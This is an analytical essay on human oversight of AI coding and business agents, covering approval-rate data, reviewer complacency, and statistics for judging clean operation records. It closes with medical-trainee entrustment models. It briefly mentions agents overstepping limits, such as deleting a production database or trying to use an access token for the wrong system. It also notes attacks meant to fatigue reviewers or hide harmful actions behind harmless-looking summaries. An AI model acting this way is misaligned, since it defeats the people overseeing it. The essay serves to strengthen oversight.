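Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

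Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because people have to pay some attention to an agent to interrupt it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) also reports, from interviews with 17 developers, that they supervise agents in several ways besides approval, including setting limits beforehand and reviewing the work afterwards.

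But the reasons people gave Claude for interrupting it suggest they were mostly managing the work rather than guarding against harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action.

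Measuring interruptions per turn also makes experienced users look more watchful than they are if their turns are longer. In Anthropic's later analysis, each prompt led to about five actions when the user was a novice at the task and about 12 when the user was an expert. If turns lengthen in the same way as people gain experience with Claude Code, new users interrupt once every 100 actions and experienced users once every 133. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task isn't the same as experience with the tool, but interruptions per turn could rise while people check less of what the agent does.

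In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to report approving actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt agents more often because they attempt harder tasks.

Experienced users probably supervise the direction of the work better but individual actions less. This helps when an agent spends ten minutes building the wrong feature, but it does little to stop a single command that deletes a database, as happened at PocketOS, because the deletion finishes before anyone can intervene.

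### Why reviewers stop noticing

Psychologists were studying this problem decades before coding agents existed. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for a developer who approves an agent's commands while writing something else. This affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

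Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people review actions much more closely either. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported reviewing six of seven types of action less closely than other developers did.

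People are also more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

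Professionals have the same difficulty. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. These are the worst rates, not typical ones, but targets in these jobs are very rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

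The size of the effect may differ for reviewers, because reading a command isn't the same as searching an X-ray. If the effect does apply to them, it complicates removing checkpoints in stages. An agent that improves proposes fewer harmful actions, which makes its reviewer worse at catching those that remain. Refusals then fall for both reasons, and the company may attribute the whole drop to the agent's improvement.

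Hospital software is a closer comparison because it interrupts doctors with warnings they can dismiss with a click. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the hospital system, with a median of 87%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that staff at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings. Studies from the previous 20 years found mostly similar rates.

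People pay less attention to each warning when they receive more of them. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which doctors' acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional warning. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. The nurses' vigilance was self-reported, and busier wards may have caused both the extra alerts and the inattention.

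Most of these overrides may well have been correct. One hospital's system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. A doctor who dismissed exactly those would have a 92% override rate without making a mistake. The harm comes when doctors get so used to dismissing false alarms that they dismiss real warnings too, a problem raised in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

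An attacker could exploit the habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Anthropic takes its 97% figure as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. Its experiment supports that conclusion, but the approval rate alone doesn't. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions and 300 of them are bad. Two very different reviewers can produce the same figure:

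| Reviewer | Bad actions refused | Good actions refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything and is always right | 300 of 300 | 0 of 9,700 | 97% |
| Refuses 3% of requests at random | 9 of 300 | 291 of 9,700 | 97% |

All the approval rate can do is put an upper limit on the catch rate:

**catch rate ≤ share of proposals refused ÷ share of proposals that are bad**

If 10% of proposals were bad and the reviewer refused only 3% of all proposals, the reviewer could have caught at most 30% of the bad ones, and the company would know it had a problem. If only 0.5% were bad, the reviewer could have caught all of them or none, so the company could not infer the catch rate from the approval rate. Companies usually want to remove a checkpoint when bad proposals have become rare, which is when the approval rate is least informative.

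A rising approval rate is just as ambiguous. Between March and August, Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, users may have paid less attention, or the users most likely to refuse may have switched to another mode.

### Measures that detect rubber-stamping

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard description of what a bank's agent may do and how well the bank has tested it. An agent counts as working under human approval only if its approval log shows real review. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent is placed in the next tier up, for agents that handle the whole task themselves, regardless of its settings. The rule is sensible because removing a checkpoint where nobody was really reviewing barely changes the risk.

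To tell whether reviewers are evaluating proposals or approving them by reflex, Hsu and colleagues suggest looking at how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, how good their decisions were in a sample, and whether they catch planted mistakes.

**Planted mistakes** are the most direct test, because the company knows the right answer. Approving one must not cause harm, so a company can do as Anthropic did and change only the text of the prompt. The main drawback is that a precise estimate requires many planted mistakes. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 94%. Catching 80 of 100 narrows this to between 71% and 87%.

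Planting many mistakes also changes the catch rate the company is trying to measure. Suppose a reviewer normally sees two bad actions in 400 requests, and the company adds 20 more. Bad actions now make up about 5% of requests instead of 0.5%, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that the reviewer will catch a larger share of them. The measured rate would then overstate the catch rate in an ordinary week. Anthropic avoided this by planting one command per person across a very large group. A company with five reviewers would have to spread its planted mistakes over months.

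IMDA also recommends checking **decision time**. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Time spent typing or clicking was less useful as a signal, since participants who found mistakes went longer without typing, perhaps because they were thinking.

Asking reviewers how confident they are is nearly useless for telling whether they caught a mistake. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the cases where they had missed the mistake. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked slightly better, but only when each person's answers were compared with their own usual answers. Eye tracking and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish catches from misses.

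Edit and rejection rates need a comparison to be useful. A reviewer who rejects 3% of ordinary requests and 80% of planted bad ones is clearly telling them apart, while one who rejects 3% of both is not. Comparing rejections of plans with rejections of commands also helps, since it shows that the people who click through commands are willing to reject plans. Edits are often better evidence than rejections, because a reviewer can reject a request without reading it but can hardly correct an amount without looking at it.

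A team can estimate the catch rate on real actions with **a second review**. Suppose a reviewer approves 9,700 of 10,000 requests and refuses 300, of which 40 were harmful. A colleague examines a random 500 of the approved actions and finds five harmful ones, or 1%. At that rate, about 97 of all the approved actions were harmful, so the first reviewer caught about 40 of 137, or 29%.

With only five harmful actions in the sample, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 56%. If the colleague misses any harmful actions, the estimate will be too high. The company should mix in some refused actions and hide the original decisions so that the colleague doesn't assume every action is fine.

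### What improves human review

The usual advice is to ask for fewer approvals. One hospital in the review of drug-safety software cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted the new system more readily. But that doesn't mean they caught more errors, and the review of alert fatigue describes the remedies proposed so far as feasible only in single-site trials.

Yan's study partly tested the effect of fewer prompts with AI agents. In one version, a model handled eight harmless actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who had to approve all 18. Fatigue had little time to develop with so few requests, so fewer prompts might still help someone who would otherwise face hundreds a day.

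In another version, participants wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the number of prompts, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They blocked fewer overreaching actions overall than people who were asked about each action individually. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a company that never wants an action taken should block it outright.

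Clearer requests are a more promising remedy. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever is in the script, which the request doesn't show. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which list the changes to a file line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without close review. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that requests show the consequences of an action and whether it can be reversed. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just be tired. Surveys can't show that clearer requests raise the catch rate, but a company could easily test this by planting the same mistakes in two versions of its requests.

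Feedback may help reviewers check the right things. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 27.8% of hidden mistakes in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51.4% in the next three. More of their checks could expose the mistake, and they understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

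The benefit of a warning can also disappear quickly. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correctly completed task came between the visible failure and the hidden mistake. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, a company shouldn't expect one alarming incident to keep its reviewers alert for long.

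Research on visual search for rare targets gives reasons to doubt some obvious ways to help reviewers catch bad actions. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce missed targets. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help, and neither did having two people search together. Adding a five-second delay to the "approve" button may therefore accomplish little, even though reviewers who catch mistakes take longer. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms.

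Planted mistakes resemble those bursts, but they have a mixed record of keeping people alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as hard to reduce. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting test cases led to no more detected cancers than having two people screen each image. Companies should plant mistakes mainly to measure how many their reviewers catch, and treat any extra alertness as a bonus.

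Paying reviewers for catches may be worth trying. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports experiments in which people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when every target earned the same. Rarity still influenced them more than reward did. The company would also have to penalise false blocks, or reviewers could earn the bonus by blocking everything.

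Choosing better reviewers may matter as much as any of this. Advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed 57% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, so the exact figures are unreliable. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. To review the database deletions, a company would probably do better with someone who knows the database well than with someone who has approved thousands of agent requests.

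## How much clean operation is enough evidence

An agent that gets one refund in 1,000 wrong has a 37% chance of issuing 1,000 refunds without a mistake, so a record of 1,000 refunds with no known mistakes doesn't prove that an agent never makes one. Its owner can instead calculate how high the failure rate could plausibly be and compare that with the rate they can tolerate. This calculation is valid only if someone notices every failure and the cases are independent and typical, which is rarely true of agent logs.

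### The limit from a record with no failures

If an agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases all go well is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

If the true failure rate were above this limit, fewer than one in 20 records of that length would be clean. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the 3/n shortcut, often called the rule of three, to doctors in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave the rule for samples above 30 and advised surgeons to remember it when they read about an operation with no complications. With ten cases, the shortcut gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

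| Cases | Limit with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% | 0.021% |

One failure raises the limit by more than half, and two roughly double it. But a rule that accepts only records with no failures will reject many good agents. Showing a failure rate below 0.04% takes about 7,500 clean cases, and an agent that fails only 0.01% of the time has a 53% chance of at least one failure in that many cases. The company could instead allow up to two failures in 15,700 cases, a test that the same agent would pass about 79% of the time. The company has to choose the test before it starts, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad agent several chances to pass.

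Restarting the count after each failure, as some promotion schemes do, has the same flaw. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time will eventually get 299 cases right in a row, which looks like proof of a failure rate below 1%. On average this takes about 1,900 cases, including 19 failures. Restarting makes sense if someone has fixed the cause of the failure, since the old failures then came from a different agent. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, so the new run has to be long enough to be convincing by itself.

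### Setting the target from costs

The net-value formula gives the failure rate a company can afford. Leaving out false blocks, approval stops paying when the loss it prevents per action, p × s × L, falls below the review cost c:

**break-even harm rate = c ÷ (s × L)**

**clean cases needed ≈ 3 × s × L ÷ c**

With a $2 review, a catch rate of one half and a $10,000 loss, the break-even rate is 0.04%, which takes about 7,500 clean cases to show. The number rises in proportion to the loss:

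| Loss per harmful action | Break-even harm rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 8% | 36 | Less than a day |
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 750 | About a week |
| $10,000 | 0.04% | 7,500 | Two and a half months |
| $1 million | 0.0004% | 750,000 | About 21 years |

Reviewing 7,500 actions costs $15,000. If the agent turns out to be nearly harmless, the company can remove the checkpoint and save that much over its next 7,500 actions. A company with 500 such actions a year would need 15 years to review that many, so it should look for another way to justify removing the checkpoint.

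The 95% standard may also be too strict for a decision that the company can reverse next week. If the company cares only about average cost, it should compare the break-even rate with the expected failure rate, which is lower than the 95% limit. A simple way to estimate the expected rate is to start by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean cases, the expected rate is then 1/(n + 2), which reaches 0.04% at about 2,500 cases. With the Jeffreys prior, another common starting assumption that gives more weight to very low and very high rates, it reaches 0.04% at only 1,250 cases.

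*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral assumptions can conflict in this way, and that using 95% limits to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. Here, the extra caution could cost $10,000 in unnecessary reviews. The paper recommends including real prior knowledge in the calculation, since it is "better to be candid than conservative".

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several upper limits also gives an overly cautious estimate. A job might involve ten kinds of action, each with 1,000 clean cases and an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. Adding the limits gives 3% for the whole job. But if the job failed 3% of the time, there would be almost no chance of all ten records being clean, and the correct limit for the whole job is still about 0.3%. The paper also objects to comparing figures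 calculated by different methods, which a company would do if it compared its agent's upper limit with its employees' average error rate.

### Failures that nobody noticed

If reviewers notice only half of an agent's failures, an agent that fails 0.04% of the time appears to fail 0.02% of the time. Ruling out a true failure rate of 0.04% then takes about 15,000 clean cases instead of 7,500.

When the checkpoint reviewers also produce the record, their catch rate cancels out of the calculation. Less attentive reviewers prevent less harm, so the harm rate must be higher for approval to be worth its cost, but they also miss more of the failures that should have appeared in the record. The company therefore needs 3 × L ÷ c clean cases, or 15,000 in this example, whether its reviewers catch 50% of failures or the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. If its reviewers catch half, the company can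 halve that number by having someone check the actions thoroughly enough to find every failure.

Some failures also take time to surface. The owner of a wrongly deleted account may not try to log in for months. If most complaints arrive within 90 days, the company should count only actions that are at least 90 days old.

Agreement with a reviewer can hide mistakes too. In shadow mode, an agent might make the same yes-or-no refund decision as the staff in 980 of 1,000 cases. If the staff are wrong in 30 of the 1,000, the agent could be wrong in as few as 10, if it was right in all 20 disagreements, or as many as 50, if it was wrong in all 20 and also repeated the staff's 30 mistakes. So 98% agreement could mean an error rate from 1% to 5%. To narrow that range, someone has to check the disputed cases and a sample of the agreed ones against something other than the reviewer's opinion, such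 as delivery records.

A company that counts only the harm that gets past approval is measuring the agent and the reviewer together. After 10,000 reviewed actions with no damage, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.03% per action for the two combined. If the reviewer stops 80% of harmful proposals, up to 0.15% of the agent's proposals could be harmful, and all of those would get through without the reviewer. The record should count every harmful proposal as a failure, including those the reviewer refused.

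### Dependent actions and easy cases

An agent that misunderstands its instructions at the start of a session may get every later action wrong, and an agent that understands them may get everything right. Fifty clean actions in one session are therefore weaker evidence than 50 from separate sessions. Survey statisticians use a formula for this that also gives a rough guide for agents:

**effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)**

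Here m is the number of actions per session, and r measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if each session succeeds or fails as a whole. For 7,500 clean actions in 150 sessions of 50, the result depends heavily on r:

| r | Effective sample size | 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,500 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | About 1,270 | 0.24% |
| 1 | 150 | 2% |

The company can't estimate r from a clean record, because there are no failures to compare. It could use minor corrections instead, for example by checking whether wrong refund amounts tend to occur in the same sessions. If it has too few corrections, the safest choice is to count sessions instead of actions. Even separate sessions aren't fully independent if they all use the same ambiguous instruction.

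A clean record made up mostly of easy cases provides little evidence about harder ones. In a shop's record of 10,000 clean refunds, 9,950 might be routine and 50 might involve something unusual, such as a foreign currency. The upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03% overall but 5.8% for the unusual refunds. If the shop then expands abroad and unusual refunds become a tenth of the total, its 10,000 clean cases are compatible with an overall failure rate of about 0.6%.

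Littlewood and Strigini argue that test results for conventional software predict its reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of that use. They also note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites. An agent developer's record with other customers is therefore useful background, but a company shouldn't add those cases to its own count. The statistics also hold only if nobody chooses cases to make the agent fail, as an attacker would. The company may also have to restart the count when the agent changes.

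### Catastrophes too rare to measure

The company described earlier takes 1,000 consequential actions a year. It would need about 300,000 clean actions to show that no more than one in 100,000 would be ruinous, which would take about 300 years.

Littlewood and Strigini studied this problem in software for aircraft, trains and nuclear plants. The target for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over its 30-year life.

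Their analysis starts with an observer who has no prior opinion of the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of going another t hours without one is:

**t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)**

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. An agent that has just run cleanly for a year has an even chance of another clean year, and a 95% chance of only about 19 more clean days. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours, the software must first run cleanly under observation for a billion hours. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million clean hours must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the software can run that long without failing.

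Fixing each failure as it appears brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 between the 40th failure and the 130th. Total running time rose from 6,380 to 74,364, so nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time to failure less than four times as long. Littlewood and Strigini explain that common faults tend to cause failures early, so the faults that remain after fixes are rare ones. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Developers who revise an agent's instructions after every mistake will probably see a similar pattern.

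Safety standards largely reflect this limit. At the time of the 1993 paper, the guidance for airliner software relied on good development practice rather than a numerical error rate, because its writers didn't trust the methods for estimating one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is hard.

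In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to be driven to establish, with 95% confidence, that they match or beat American drivers' rates of deaths, injuries and crashes. Those rates were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
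|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures on the way | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the second row allows for failures, and a car that really is 20% better has an 80% chance of passing it. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. For a car that is only 5% better, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove their cars' safety by test driving before releasing them, and they recommended other tests, pilot projects and rules that could change as evidence came in.

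### What driverless cars have shown since

The evidence has grown much faster than a fleet of 100 cars would have allowed. Google's project became Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service. In February 2023, it published results for its first million miles without a human driver, during which its cars had two collisions of the kind people typically report to the police (Waymo, 2023). According to Waymo (2026), the total had passed 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and was 271.3 million three months later.

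On its safety data page, Waymo compares those miles with human driving in the same areas. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault. The figures imply about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American organisation funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion using data from an earlier period. Their *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. From the crash reports, they kept only incidents that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction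 in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Deaths are still too rare for a reliable comparison between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national average that includes freeways, which Waymo's comparisons leave out. Human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the same distance at the 2013 national rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes, so it doesn't publish one.

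The driving record supports removing human control in stages, since the strongest evidence came from cars that were already operating without drivers in a few cities. But that evidence depended on information that companies using agents often lack. Waymo could compare its cars with decades of police data on human drivers, while few companies know how often their own employees delete the wrong account. Waymo also counted its miles, whereas IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for its competitors because they didn't publish their driverless mileage. A company that logs an agent's incidents but not its total actions won't be able to calculate an incident rate either.

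Waymo also combines results from many software releases, because each release alone has too little data. The 95% reduction is therefore an average across those releases, and a new release could be worse. Waymo uses a separate safety assessment to decide whether to deploy a release, and later uses the crash data to check that the assessment is working.

### Starting with evidence from before deployment

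People discouraged by these numbers often reply that nobody starts from ignorance. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly before using it, or deployed similar agents without trouble. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to use such evidence without overstating it. The company states only the belief it can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that belief.

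For example, a company might be 90% confident from earlier tests that its agent's harm rate is no higher than 0.01%. It wants to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.04%. The worst case consistent with its belief is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is just above 0.04%. After n clean cases, its confidence is:

**0.9 × 0.9999^n ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.9996^n)**

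The company's confidence reaches 95% at about 2,500 cases, a third of the 7,500 required without prior evidence. If it had started only 50% confident, it would need about 9,800 cases.

The result depends on whether the company can justify the 90%. One basis is past success with the same development method. If ten earlier agents all met the target, the simple method above gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance, about 92%, of meeting it. But showing that each of the ten had a harm rate below 0.01% would have taken about 30,000 clean cases per agent, and the estimate only applies if the new agent is similar to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini say there is no convincing measure of similarity for software, and that developers' strong claims for their methods usually rest on little evidence. They conclude that combining evidence helps, but not enough to prove the extreme reliability that aircraft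 need. The company can therefore reasonably use prior evidence to shorten a test for $10,000 mistakes, but not to rule out a one-in-a-million disaster.

### Testing hard cases directly

A company can also collect difficult cases instead of waiting for them. If unusual refunds make up 1% of the total and account for nearly all the risk, 3,000 clean tests on unusual refunds put an upper bound of 0.1% on their failure rate. Unusual refunds then add at most 0.001 percentage points to the overall failure rate. Establishing the same bound with ordinary traffic would take about 300,000 clean cases.

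Waymo did something similar by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company could likewise put its agent in copies of the situations in which other agents deleted databases, using a test database.

The weakness of simulating hard cases is that somebody has to know which cases are hard. Engineers can load a bridge beyond normal use and infer that it will hold under lighter loads. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning fails for software, because software tends to fail on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, rather than under heavy load. Simulated cases are therefore more useful for finding faults than for proving that none remain.

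### Counting near misses

If disasters are too rare to count, a company can count events that might have led to one, such as a permission check blocking an agent's attempt to use an access token for the wrong system. Twenty blocked attempts in 10,000 actions are far more informative than zero disasters. But to estimate the risk of disaster, the company also needs to know how often such attempts would have caused one if they had not been blocked, and it usually has to guess.

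Estimating the rate of serious failures from the rate of minor ones can be far off, as Waymo's data show. The human drivers in its comparison had about 58 serious crashes for every 1,024 that caused any injury. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones, but there were three. Part of the reason may be that Waymo's cars avoided some kinds of crash much more than others. Their injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but their rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. An agent could just as easily show the opposite pattern, with few minor mistakes but a larger share of serious ones. Near misses are more useful for detecting a change than for estimating the risk of disaster. If blocked attempts double in a month, the company should postpone removing the checkpoint, even if it doesn't know the exact risk.

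### Limiting the loss

Limiting the possible loss is the most effective way to reduce the evidence required. If an undo window cuts the cost of a mistake from $10,000 to $200, the break-even harm rate rises from 0.04% to 2%, and the company needs about 150 clean cases instead of 7,500.

Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extremely reliable software. Under British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. Plants needed separate safety mechanisms to reach a lower overall risk.

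The same approach can show, without centuries of observation, that a severe loss from an agent is unlikely. A customer's records are permanently lost only if the agent wrongly deletes them and the backup also fails. A company might use 7,500 clean actions to show that wrong deletions occur in at most 0.04% of actions, and 300 successful test restores to show that backups fail at most 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the risk of permanent loss is at most 0.0004% per action. Showing that directly would take 750,000 clean actions. The failures aren't independent if the agent's access token also covers the backups, because one mistake could then destroy both the records and their backups.

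## How medicine decides when a trainee may work unsupervised

Hospitals let trainees work alone on far less evidence than these calculations require. A rule proposed at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands would let a medical student check stable patients' vital signs with no supervisor in the room after experienced staff have watched the student take each measurement successfully twice. If those two successes were the only evidence, the student's failure rate could plausibly be as high as 78%.

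The hospital also knows that the student has studied anatomy, has done each measurement at least five times, and will probably call someone if a patient looks ill. Treating an agent like a trainee makes sense only if a company can learn similar things about the agent.

### Tasks that a hospital can hand over separately

The Utrecht rule is an example from *Curriculum development for the workplace using Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* (ten Cate, Chen and colleagues, 2015). Olle ten Cate, who works at Utrecht, introduced entrustable professional activities in 2005. Each is a unit of professional work that a supervisor can hand over completely once a trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Giving an anaesthetic to an uncomplicated patient qualifies, but "demonstrating professional behaviour" doesn't, because hospitals don't decide at some point to let a trainee do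 that alone.

A written description sets the limits of each permission. The Utrecht check-up covers taking five measurements, explaining them to the patient and reporting the results. It applies only to stable patients aged 18 or older, and the permission expires after a year without practice.

An activity can be too broad to judge or so narrow that permission to do it means little. Ten Cate and colleagues recommend not many more than ten formal decisions a year for each trainee. One proposed list for a three-year internal medicine programme has 16 activities, while one for family medicine has 76. A company must also choose how broad to make each task type it defines for an agent.

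For each activity, a trainee moves through five levels of supervision. The guide covers the check-up only up to level 3, so the last two examples below show how it might continue.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch | A student watches a nurse check a patient |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | The student takes the measurements while the nurse watches, ready to step in |
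| 3 | Act with a supervisor quickly available | The student checks the patient alone and calls the nurse if something looks wrong |
| 4 | Act with only distant oversight | A doctor checks patients overnight, and a senior doctor reads the records the next day |
| 5 | Supervise juniors | The doctor watches new students do the check-up |

An approval checkpoint is stricter than level 2, where the supervisor lets the student act and intervenes only if necessary. The biggest change comes at level 3, because the student now decides when to involve someone else. Hospitals can make this change more gradual. A more detailed version of the scale for medical students divides level 3 into three parts. The supervisor first double-checks every finding, then only the key ones, and finally reviews the findings remotely, for example by phone.

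### Decisions on the day and formal decisions

A supervisor might let a trainee do a procedure this afternoon because a colleague who knows the patient is nearby. If it goes well, the supervisor might allow it tomorrow when the colleague is away. Educators call each of these an ad hoc entrustment decision, which applies to one situation and gives the trainee no lasting permission.

These decisions depend on more than the trainee's skill. Ten Cate, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *Entrustment Decision Making in Clinical Training*, list the supervisor, the situation, the task and the relationship between supervisor and trainee as other influences. In emergency medicine, according to *Factors Affecting Entrustment and Autonomy in Emergency Medicine*, some senior doctors trust trainees more readily than others do. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills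 Performance* found that stronger students earned more trust, but the performance needed for a given level of trust varied between clinical placements and tasks.

A summative entrustment decision is closer to a driving licence. It gives lasting permission to work at a stated level of supervision, and other staff can rely on it. Jonker, Klasen and colleagues (2024), in *Entrustment with health care tasks*, describe it as a decision that a team makes from adequate assessment data. The team can use past ad hoc decisions as evidence, including whether each one turned out to be justified. It also draws on:

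- Short observations of real work, usually 5 to 15 minutes each, repeated many times.
- Written tests and simulations.
- Feedback from several people who work with the trainee.
- Case discussions of 10 to 15 minutes, in which an assessor asks the trainee to explain their reasoning and say what they would have done if the patient had been different.

Asking "what if" questions in a case discussion is an easy way to cover situations that rarely occur. The answers would be weaker evidence about an agent, since Pochampally's models stopped to ask less often when acting than when answering hypothetical questions. But a company can put its agent in an unusual situation a hundred times, which a hospital can't do with a trainee.

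A trainee needs more than skill to be formally approved for unsupervised work. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate names four conditions for trust: ability, integrity, reliability and humility. Integrity includes admitting to a skipped check when asked. Humility means knowing one's limits and asking for help. The 2015 guide treats recognising a limit and being willing to ask for help as separate qualities, since a trainee may know a case is too hard and still not call anyone.

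### How dependable the ratings are

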